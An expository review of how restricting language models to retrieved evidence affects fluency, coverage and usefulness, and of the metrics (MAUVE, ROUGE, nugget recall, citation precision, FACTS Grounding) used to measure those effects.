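# The cost of constraining language models to retrieved evidence: effects on fluency, coverage and usefulness, and how they are measured

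## What it means to constrain a model to retrieved evidence

A grounding constraint is a rule or mechanism that limits a language model's answer to what a supplied set of documents says. Developers impose one mainly so that readers can check the answer against its source, such as a contract clause for a lawyer or a clinical guideline for a nurse. Constraints range from a one-sentence instruction to software that blocks every word the source does not contain. The usual worry is that a constrained answer reads worse, covers less and is less useful than an unconstrained one. Whether that is true depends on what the constraint forbids and what the model would have written without it.

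### Parametric knowledge and evidence

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and this stores many facts in the weights. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from those weights alone.

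Language models store many facts in their weights but cannot always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the original passage as a lead-in, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before answering. Recall was worse for rare facts than for popular ones. An answer from the weights also comes without a source that a reader could check.

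In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the standard approach, a search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the software adds them to the prompt as evidence. A passage that gives a date makes the model far more likely to write that date. But the model still computes each token from both the prompt and its weights, so even with the right passage in the prompt, it can write something the passage does not contain.

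Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory even when they have retrieved passages. They chose a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify this way came from memory. The share increased with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, for one 7-billion-parameter model. Models seem to rely less on a passage when it is implausible.

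Whether a model follows a claim in its prompt also depends on how the claim is worded. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, put false claims about colors into the prompt and varied only how firmly the prompt stated them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the claims 90% of the time when the prompt asserted them firmly, for example that the grass was "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when it presented them as unverified rumors.

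A model may also fall back on its own knowledge when the retrieved evidence lacks the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses the term "parametric overreliance" for cases such as a model working out a figure from general financial knowledge when the documents did not contain the answer. Models are more likely to answer without support when the passages look relevant. In the legal tests of *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74–77% of the time when three common search methods had found passages on the right topic that lacked the answer.

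Models do not always keep to a document, even when told to. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested this kind of grounding by telling models to answer long-form requests using only an attached document. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave acceptable answers to 74.2% of requests, although some answers failed for being too vague rather than for going beyond the document. The same suite tests recall from memory with separate questions, and a model's scores for recall and grounding can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 62.1% on grounding, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on recall and 69.0% on grounding. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

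### Best-effort, soft and hard grounding

Systems differ in how firmly they hold a model to its evidence. Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, distinguish three degrees. In best-effort grounding, as in standard RAG, the evidence is in the prompt and the model may or may not use it. Soft grounding uses training rewards, self-critique or revision to discourage unsupported claims, but does not rule them out. One of their examples is RARR, which retrieves evidence for a finished draft and rewrites statements that may lack support. Hard grounding requires the system to support, cite, revise or withhold each claim. GopherCite comes close to this by answering with attributable quotations and abstaining (declining to answer) when support is weak. All 13 core search-and-reasoning systems that Poudel and colleagues classified use best-effort or soft grounding.

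*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) expresses the contrast between hard and soft in probabilities. Write p(y) for the probability that the unconstrained model gives answer y to a question, and F for the set of answers that the evidence permits. Hard grounding rules out everything outside F and scales up the rest:

p_hard(y) = p(y) / p(F) if y is in F, and 0 otherwise.

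Soft grounding keeps every answer possible and marks each one down by a penalty E(y) for its conflict with the evidence. In the standard form of such a penalty,

p_soft(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λE(y)),

where λ = 0 gives back the unconstrained model and a larger λ brings the result closer to the hard rule.

The hard rule implicitly assumes that the evidence is complete. If the retrieved pages don't mention a drug's real side effect, the rule removes it from the answer just as it would remove an invented one. The formal analysis therefore supports soft grounding with some slack when the evidence has gaps, and hard constraints only when completeness is explicitly assumed.

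Poudel and colleagues similarly expect that hard grounding will make answers easier to audit in practice, but may reduce what they cover when retrieval fails or the automatic check for support makes mistakes. None of the studies they reviewed varied strictness alone. This is a serious gap because systems with stricter and looser grounding usually also differ in their model, search engine and training.

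### Support and the five kinds of answer

The basic relation between an answer and its evidence is support. Evidence supports a claim if, read in its own context, it is enough to establish the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test, in which a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". A passage saying that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, though the number 25 appears nowhere in the passage. The test allows some outside knowledge. For example, the running times of three films support a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

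Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, used this relation to define five kinds of answer. Let u be a sentence of the answer and Q the quotes it cites. Q ⇒ u means that the quotes entail the sentence, so that it conveys no more than they do; Q ⇔ u means that the two convey the same information. One of their sample questions asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. Suppose that the evidence consists of two short passages:

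- Passage A: Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, is the largest moon in the solar system.
- Passage B: Ganymede has a diameter of 5,268 km and is larger than the planet Mercury.

| Kind of answer | Condition | The question answered this way |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself a quote | Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, is the largest moon in the solar system. (A) Ganymede has a diameter of 5,268 km and is larger than the planet Mercury. (B) |
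| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains each quote word for word, in quotation marks | "Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, is the largest moon in the solar system" (A), and it "has a diameter of 5,268 km and is larger than the planet Mercury" (B). |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | Ganymede, which orbits Jupiter, is bigger than every other moon in the solar system. (A) It measures 5,268 km across, which makes it bigger than the planet Mercury. (B) |
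| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, is 5,268 km across. (A, B) |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u; other claims may have no source | Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, which Galileo discovered in 1610, is 5,268 km across. (A, B) |

The entailed answer omits Mercury, which the question didn't ask about, and combines the two passages to conclude that Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon. The equivalence condition forbids both the omission and the inference. The abstractive answer adds a claim about Galileo from the model's weights. The claim is true, but neither passage addresses it. Human raters in the study found answers lower in this list more useful, but took longer to check them.

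### Why support is not truth

Support is a relation between a claim and a text, so a false text supports false claims. If the only passage in the prompt says that grass is purple, then "the grass is purple" is supported, while the true claim that it is green is not. Rashkin and colleagues say that they do not judge factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, likewise count evidence as sufficient if it yields a plausible answer, even a wrong one, because a system in use has no reference answers to check against. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats support and truth as separate targets. It tests a generation method both on staying with a passage that is right and on recovering the true answer when the passage is wrong. Always ignoring the evidence would improve results on the second test but worsen them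 on the first.

Support also does not show where a claim came from. A model can write an answer from memory and then cite whichever passage agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that up to 57% of citations were to documents the model had not relied on. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control missing from the earlier method and put the share at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. In Abbas and colleagues' tampering experiment, the four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they had made from memory, about the same rate as for claims drawn from the passages. A model can therefore meet a support requirement on a question it would have answered identically without evidence, and tests on such questions will understate how much the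 constraint degrades its answers.

### Three suspected costs

Stilted prose is the most visible worry. A source sentence has pronouns, a tense and a train of thought that suit its original page, so it seldom fits neatly into an answer to someone else's question. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a user asks when the next film in the *Divergent* series comes out. The quoted answer was that there would be no further film "as 'Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day'". Paraphrasing allowed the grammar to change, and that answer was that nobody ever made the film. The formula for hard grounding suggests why tighter rules should make the prose worse. When p(F) is very small, the model would hardly ever have written any of the permitted answers by itself, and much of a model's fluency comes from writing text to which it assigns high probability.

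An answer may lack content because the evidence doesn't include a fact that the model could have supplied from its weights. The evidence may also contain the fact, but the chosen quotation may leave it out. When a model was asked who played Jack's mother in the series *30 Rock*, it quoted a sentence about what "she" had won for the role that didn't include her name, although the retrieved text did. A cautious model can also omit content by making hardly any claims in order to avoid unsupported ones. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges is nearly worthless as a summary, even though it is fully grounded in the report.

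An answer can also read well, contain the needed facts and still fit the question badly. One multi-step question in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers give only each director's nationality, because "No" appears in no source and the equivalence condition does not allow the inference. Another question calls for an explanation of the Episcopal Church's hierarchy for a third-grader, but the quoted answer includes the phrase "bicameral General Convention". Paraphrasing fixes the vocabulary but cannot shorten the answer or draw a conclusion. Requiring only that the sources entail the answer would allow all of these changes and still exclude unsupported claims. If the diagnosis is right, much of the loss in usefulness should therefore come from requiring equivalence rather than from requiring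 support.

### When the search is to blame

When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, the user sees a vague reply or a refusal. Worledge and colleagues note that the user cannot distinguish this from the *30 Rock* case, where the passages contained the answer but the model did not use it. They separated the two causes by hand for abstentions. On 300 questions with sources retrieved from the web, their systems abstained 44 times. In 32 of those cases the sources did not address the question, and in the other 12 they did but the model still declined to answer. The systems never abstained on 300 questions from datasets that supply sources containing the answer, though the two sets contain different sorts of question, which may account for part of the contrast.

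When a model restricted to retrieved passages fails to answer a question, the restriction and poor retrieval often both contribute. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, instructed a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". It got 77.6% of answers right with retrieved passages, and 83.7% when it had no passages and was allowed to answer from memory. Given true but irrelevant passages under the strict instruction, it abstained in all 147 runs. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but reported insufficient information when using retrieval. Either better retrieval or a looser instruction would have fixed that answer. The test covers only 37 distinct questions, most of them about famous subjects, where answering from memory works best.

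*IRB* (2026), a paper on building factuality benchmarks, sorts such cases by whether the model can answer correctly without retrieval and whether retrieval succeeds. When retrieval fails, a strict rule discards a correct answer if the model could have given one, and prevents a fabrication if it could not. When the model can answer and retrieval also succeeds, bad retrieval cannot explain an error, yet *IRB* found that no model was perfect even then. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the evidence was insufficient, sometimes on questions they had got wrong without any evidence. A rule that made the models abstain in all these cases would remove those correct answers along with the many wrong ones.

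The cleanest way to remove retrieval from the comparison is to give every system the same passages, chosen in advance because they contain the answer. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used this method to test which of two models stayed closer to its sources, counting contradictions of the text and unsupported additions separately. With the passages fixed, any fault comes from the model or its instructions. However, the method can't detect the problem that Fasolino's test exposed, where the search misses a fact and a rule against using memory stops the model from supplying it.

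## Scoring fluency, coverage and usefulness

Giving two systems the same passages removes retrieval from the comparison, but several of the usual scores also change with answer length. This can affect the comparison because a model that isn't allowed to add anything from memory often has less to write. Researchers designed many of the usual scores for other tasks, such as judging summaries or continuations of web pages.

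### Fluency ratings, perplexity and model judges

The most direct way to measure fluency is to ask people to rate it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, showed annotators a query and an answer and asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that "The response is fluent and cohesive". The four commercial search engines they tested averaged between 4.40 and 4.59, so close to the top of the scale that it leaves little room to detect differences in style. Ratings fell only from 4.48 to 4.36 on questions that required combining several table cells or sources, even though the engines often joined statements awkwardly in those answers.

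Perplexity is an automatic alternative. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Test-set perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, so it does not involve the model's own answers. To measure generation perplexity, researchers run the model's answers through a second model and compare the result with the perplexity of human text.

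Nonsense can easily score well on generation perplexity. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) produced texts whose first 15% was random tokens, then chose the remaining tokens to bring the running perplexity close to the human level. These texts differed from human text in perplexity by 0.05, compared with 1.54 for the best normal sampling method. Perplexity probably also misses much of the awkwardness that quotation causes. Copied sentences are ordinary human prose, so averaging hides the few surprising tokens at the joins among many unsurprising ones.

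Another language model can also judge the answer. It receives the question, the answer and a written criterion, and returns a grade or a preference. This is cheaper than paying people, and a judge that reads the whole answer can notice a bad join. But model judges have biases. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. They were judging grounding, but I see no reason why the same bias wouldn't affect judgments of style. Changing the scorer can even reverse a result, as it did in an experiment on instructions described in the next section.

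### MAUVE

Papers on cited answers often report a score called MAUVE under the heading of fluency. It compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones. Let P be the distribution of human texts and Q the distribution of the system's texts. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(A|B) = Σ A(x) · log( A(x) / B(x) ),

which is large when A often produces texts that B rarely produces, and infinite when A produces something B never does. To avoid infinities, Pillutla and colleagues compare P and Q with mixtures of the two, R_λ = λP + (1−λ)Q. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

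( exp(−c · KL(Q|R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P|R_λ)) ).

MAUVE is the area under this curve. The first coordinate falls when the system writes text that people would not, and the second falls when people write text that the system does not. The constant c sets the scale, and Pillutla and colleagues recommend 5. The maximum score is 1, reached only if the two distributions are identical. Many papers report the score multiplied by 100.

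The software estimates the score from samples because it can't sum over every possible text. A language model, GPT-2 Large by default, turns each text into a vector. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 500 groups, and the software counts how many human and machine texts fall into each group. It then applies the formula to the two sets of counts.

MAUVE worked well for its original purpose. Its rankings of web text continuations by versions of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human-like the text was. Its scores also fell as the texts got longer, which was correct because GPT-2 tended to wander off topic.

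However, MAUVE's formula has no term for fluency. Suppose the clustering produces only two groups, short answers and long ones. Half of the human-written answers fall in each group, while a constrained system writes only short ones. With c = 5, MAUVE is about 0.28, even if every system answer is perfectly fluent.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automatically scores answers with citations. On ASQA, its dataset of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT scored 66.6 out of 100 on MAUVE. Copying the first two sentences of the top retrieved Wikipedia passage scored 67.2, but copying the entire passage scored 20.8. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the passage's length, since passages run to 100 words and the human answers average 65.

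On ELI5, GPT-4 had a MAUVE score of 38.4, while a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with no training in following instructions scored 50.0. ChatGPT scored 57.2 with retrieved passages and 32.6 without them. If MAUVE measured fluency, ChatGPT's scores would mean that the passages greatly improved its prose. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores on ELI5 mainly to longer answers. They cut every text to 100 words before scoring, but texts shorter than that can still differ in length.

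Gao and colleagues therefore use MAUVE mainly as a sanity check that scores are high enough. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) leaves it out of the main analysis because it is unstable and sensitive to length, but *FineRef* (2026) still reports it as fluency. I would not read a drop in MAUVE as a loss of fluency unless the answers compared have similar lengths. MAUVE also scores a set of texts as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which answers read badly.

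### ROUGE and BERTScore

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference text. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the answer "The bridge opened in 1923" shares four of its five words. "Traffic first crossed it in 1932" shares only two, although it is right and the first answer is wrong. The two answers are equally fluent. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words, so synonyms can count as matches, but it still measures closeness to a reference.

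The labels that papers give these scores can mislead. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses ROUGE-L to assess "overall quality and textual coherence", whereas *FineRef* more accurately calls it similarity. Gao and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of quality. On ELI5, returning the top retrieved passage scored 19.1, close to ChatGPT's 20.6, although the passages contained a quarter as many of the facts in the human answers as ChatGPT's answers did.

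What ROUGE or BERTScore measures also depends on the reference text. A high score against a human answer means that the system wrote something similar. Liu and colleagues instead compared each answer with the sentences it cited, using BERTScore and BLEU, which measures word overlap as ROUGE does. In that comparison, a high score means that the system copied or closely paraphrased its source.

### Coverage

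Answer coverage is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that a given answer contains. To compute it, someone has to list those facts and check each answer against the list.

ASQA comes with a list of short answers for each question. For the question of when the US broke away from England, the list includes the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783. ALCE counts how many of the listed answers appear word for word in the response. ELI5 has no short answers, so Gao and colleagues had an older OpenAI model write three brief claims based on each human answer. Claim recall is the share of these claims that the response entails, as judged by a second model trained to tell whether one text entails another.

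Generating the claims and checking them with an entailment model both introduce errors. The researchers checked by hand and found that 112 of 120 generated claims were relevant and faithful to the human answer, and that the entailment model was right 80% of the time. Most systems in the main ELI5 comparison scored below 19%, so an error rate of one in five could explain much of the difference between them. Three claims are also a small sample of what a good explanation might include.

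ALCE's retrieval figures help to show where coverage is lost. On ASQA, the top five passages contained 56.8% of the listed answers, and ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%. So the search missed about 43% of the answers, and the model omitted at least another 16% that the passages contained. Readers given only the 40.4% figure couldn't tell how much of the loss a better search engine would fix.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, calls the listed facts "nuggets". The method dates from TREC's 2003 question-answering track. An assessor compiles the nuggets, then reads each system's answer to see which nuggets it contains (*The Great Nugget Recall*, 2025). Language models can now do both steps.

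In the 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer contained a nugget fully, partly or not at all. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), nuggets are either "vital", meaning that a full answer needs them, or merely "okay". The main score is

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets.

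A partly stated nugget receives no credit. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related TREC track on report writing that stores its nuggets as question-and-answer pairs. An assessor first decides which questions a good report should answer, so the list of nuggets is based on what the reader needs.

The source of the claims used to score coverage can favor either grounded or ungrounded systems. TREC's 2025 nuggets come from documents that the assessment marked as relevant, so a system that uses only documents could in principle include them all. ELI5's claims come from Reddit users, who were not limited to what ALCE can retrieve. The top 100 passages contained only 31.8% of these claims, and the top five contained 9.6%. ChatGPT's claim recall was 12.0% with five passages and 18.6% with none. A strict grounding constraint would therefore appear to reduce coverage much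 more on ELI5 than on TREC's nuggets, even if the model behaved identically. One remedy is the additional score in *FineRef*, which counts correct content only if the retrieved passages support it.

Coverage scores also tend to reward length. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) found that longer answers generally had higher coverage within a topic. The average rank correlation was 0.42 in one batch of topics and 0.72 in another that used automatic nuggets. The longer answers came from differently designed systems, so length may not be the only reason for their higher scores, but the metric does not penalize padding. In the official results, median strict vital recall ranged widely across the three batches, at 0.716, 0.488 and 0.155, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without others from the same batch.

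The 2026 track is also poorly suited to isolating the effect of a constraint. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) notes that the organizers dropped the task in which all systems wrote from the same supplied passages. Each system now finds its own evidence, so a low score can come from poor retrieval or poor writing.

### Answer rate

Coverage normally describes only the answers a system gives. The answer rate is the share of questions it answers instead of abstaining. Among the search engines that Liu and colleagues tested on 1,450 queries, NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7%, while each of the others declined fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI displayed its answers within a normal page of search results, so users could still read those results when it abstained.

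A system can look better by answering only the easier questions. In a test of search ability, Cheng and colleagues reported accuracy both on all questions and on attempted ones. Claude 4.5 Opus was right on 88.2% of the questions it attempted, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6%. But it declined to answer 16.9% of the questions, compared with 4.4% for Gemini, so it answered only 73.2% of all questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 83.8%. Both rankings are valid, but the one based on attempted questions matters more if a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

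### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Liu and colleagues count every sentence that makes a claim about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic." A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. An answer that cited the entire internet after every sentence would have high citation recall and terrible citation precision. Partial support complicates the definition. Suppose that a sentence says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the sentence alone, but together they do. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct:

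citation precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N,

where N is the number of citations and T_full is the number that fully support their sentence. T_partial counts partly supporting citations, but only where a sentence's citations support it jointly and none does so alone.

ALCE automates citation recall and citation precision with its entailment model, which outputs only yes or no. For recall, it joins the cited passages and checks whether they entail the sentence. For precision, it rejects a citation if that passage alone does not entail the sentence and the other cited passages still do. This wrongly penalizes a passage that supports part of a sentence when the others support all of it. The automatic results matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

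Copying retrieved text is an easy way to get high citation scores. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer and cited that passage, citation recall was 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the listed facts, less than half of ChatGPT's share. High citation scores also don't guarantee correct answers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used deliberately misleading questions, Perplexity's citation precision was 74.1%, although the questions misled it 31.6% of the time.

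Automatic scores become less reliable once a system optimizes for them. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On a sample from ASQA, these answers scored 83.9% automatically but 79.3% with human judges. For ordinary ChatGPT answers, the two scores were within a point. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a stronger version of this effect at TREC 2025. Filtering citations raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 in one track, where the filter worked much like the official scorer. In another track, where people judged the citations, scores for the same team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks differ in other ways too, but the near-perfect automatic scores clearly cannot be trusted on their own. This matters especially for systems that delete unsupported sentences, since they often use the same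 kind of checker that later grades them.

### Usefulness to a reader

Perceived utility is a reader's rating of how well an answer serves the question. Liu and colleagues measured it on the same five-point scale as fluency, asking how much readers agreed that "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query". The rating can capture whether the answer addresses what the person wanted to know, which a list of facts can't, but readers usually rate an answer without checking it.

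The human ratings in ALCE show that answers can get similar utility ratings even when their citations differ widely in quality. On ELI5, Gao and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT with the best of four answers, and Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. Average utility was between 3.5 and 3.6 for all three, yet people judged that citations fully supported 50.8% of the sentences from ordinary ChatGPT and only 13.4% of those from Vicuna. A constraint might therefore nearly quadruple the share of supported sentences without affecting perceived utility, and a stable utility rating doesn't show that a constraint left the content intact.

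Pairwise votes ask a reader to choose between two answers to the same question. This can reveal small differences when both answers would get a 4 out of 5. To turn many votes into a ranking, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength w_i such that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_i − w_j))).

A difference of 0.7 in strength means that the stronger system wins about two votes in three. The strengths are only relative, so even the strongest system may be useless. Each vote also combines style, content and trust into one choice, and voters have their own biases.

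Task success is the most convincing measure of usefulness. Researchers give people a task, such as choosing the right form or deciding whether a contract allows something, and count how often they get it right with each type of answer. People who rely on an answer that is pleasant to read but wrong will fail the task. Such studies are slow, and their results depend on the task and the participants. ALCE, the TREC track and FACTS Grounding don't use them. Gao and colleagues use correctness as a stand-in for usefulness because human ratings of utility are hard to automate.

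For readers who check sources, usefulness also depends on time to verify, the time someone needs to decide whether a sentence's citations support it. An experimenter shows the sentence with its sources and times the decision. The time is meaningful only alongside the accuracy of the decision, since a reader who accepts every citation without checking will decide quickly. Time to verify also depends on how much text a citation points to. ALCE uses 100-word passages as citations instead of whole web pages, partly because people can verify them more easily. Liu and colleagues' trained annotators needed about four minutes for each cited answer, including rating its fluency and utility, which is probably longer than most users would take.

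### How FACTS Grounding treats safe but useless answers

FACTS Grounding, the document-based test described earlier, is designed to stop models from scoring well by writing almost nothing. Each of its 1,719 requests comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Model judges check whether every claim that needs support has it, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. They separately check whether the response adequately addresses the request. Responses that fail this second check count as inaccurate, including replies like the vague summary of wind energy described earlier.

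In the first version, from January 2025, this rule lowered scores by 1–5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dropped from 85.6% to 83.6%. These changes are small, but the rule was also lenient. It disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed, and in a separate test each judge appears to have missed 63–81% of the evasive responses. Many uninformative answers may therefore have remained eligible.

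The judges of grounding made many mistakes as well. Compared with human labels, the three judges in the first version accepted between 32% and 56% of the responses that were not fully grounded. The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, uses the same requests with a revised prompt and two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Their macro-F1 scores against human labels were both about 65 out of 100. (Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on grounded and ungrounded responses, so that the rarer kind counts equally.)

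In Cheng and colleagues' December 2025 results for v2, OpenAI's o4-mini scored lowest, at 29.3%, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The best models of early 2025 had scored above 80% on the same requests under the old judges. Stricter judging probably explains why much newer models score lower, so results are not comparable across versions.

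Even with perfect judges, the final score would not measure coverage. A response that mentions two of a document's six relevant points can pass if a judge thinks it addresses the request. A response can also fail for opposite reasons, either inventing one detail or evading the request. The same suite's test on questions about images avoids this by reporting coverage and freedom from contradiction separately. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar overall accuracy on that test (44.1% and 46.9%), but GPT-5 was better at avoiding contradictions (64.7% to 58.8%) and Gemini was better at including essential facts (67.7% to 59.9%).

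### A worked example

Suppose a question needs five facts. A model with no constraint includes all five in six sentences, four of them supported by its citations. Under a strict rule, it writes three sentences, all supported, that include three of the facts. Now suppose both systems typically perform this way over 100 questions, except that the strict system abstains on 30.

| Measure | Free system | Strict system |
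|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Coverage of answered questions | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Answer rate | 100/100 = 1.00 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| Coverage of all questions | 1.00 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |

The strict rule looks like a clear improvement if citation recall is the only metric. On FACTS Grounding, the free answer would fail because of its two unsupported sentences, and the strict one would pass if the judges considered three facts enough. But coverage is lower under the strict rule, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.58 when abstentions count as zero. Abstentions don't affect citation recall because they add no unsupported sentences.

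These numbers still don't show whether the strict rule removed anything worth keeping. If the free answer's two extra facts were in its two unsupported sentences, both answers have three supported facts, and the rule removed what it was supposed to remove. But if all five facts were in the four supported sentences, the rule removed two facts that the evidence contained. To distinguish these cases, the scorer has to check support for each needed fact, instead of averaging support and coverage separately.

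The 30 abstentions need a similar check. If the evidence lacked the answer to 20 of those questions, the rule required the system to abstain on them, and only the other 10 were false refusals. Over the 80 questions the evidence could answer, the strict system's coverage is 70 × 0.60 / 80, or about 0.53. The 0.60 is its coverage on the questions it answered, while the 0.42 also includes the search engine's failures. Comparing the two systems on the 70 questions both answered would be fairer still, since those may be easier than the rest.

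## Instructing the model to use only the supplied facts

The simplest grounding constraint is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Answer the question using only the provided facts". It works with any model and needs no training or extra software, but the model can ignore it. To measure its effects, researchers give a model the same questions and evidence under a strict prompt and a permissive one, then compare the answers. Isolating the effect of the restriction is difficult because the two prompts usually differ in other ways too.

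### A strict and a permissive prompt

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports 16 experiments on how six models answer questions from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University – country – South Korea". The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

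The 125 questions came from two benchmarks based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The 82 from LC-QuAD take one or two steps ("hops") through the graph, and the 43 from QALD take three or more. Canedo used each benchmark's own database queries, rather than a search engine, to find the triples that lead to the answer, then added triples about nearby entities to bring the total to 50.

The strict prompt instructed the model to use only the provided facts and to respond with a line beginning "Answer:", followed by a list of the triples it used as evidence. The permissive prompt included the instruction "Use the provided information along with your own knowledge to answer the question" and didn't specify a format.

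Canedo scored answers with F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are correct (precision, P) with the share of the correct answer's words that it includes (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "Seoul" and the model gives "Seoul, South Korea", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

### When the prompt contains no facts

In one experiment, Canedo replaced the facts with the statement "No facts are available." Average F1 was 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 without the restriction. A reworded strict prompt gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrasing. The models could evidently answer many of these questions from memory, but mostly didn't when told to use only the supplied facts.

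The paper's summary attributes the 0.299 to the permissive prompt, but according to later sections, this baseline used a third prompt, which asked the model to "answer to the best of your knowledge". The difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts.

The low F1 score mostly shows that the models followed the instruction, so it doesn't measure how a strict prompt affects a working system. A model that may use only the supplied facts, and has none, cannot properly answer any question, and F1 gives a refusal zero. Researchers create this situation when they include a no-evidence baseline in an evaluation. It rarely occurs in a working system, because a search engine normally returns its closest matches even when none of them is relevant.

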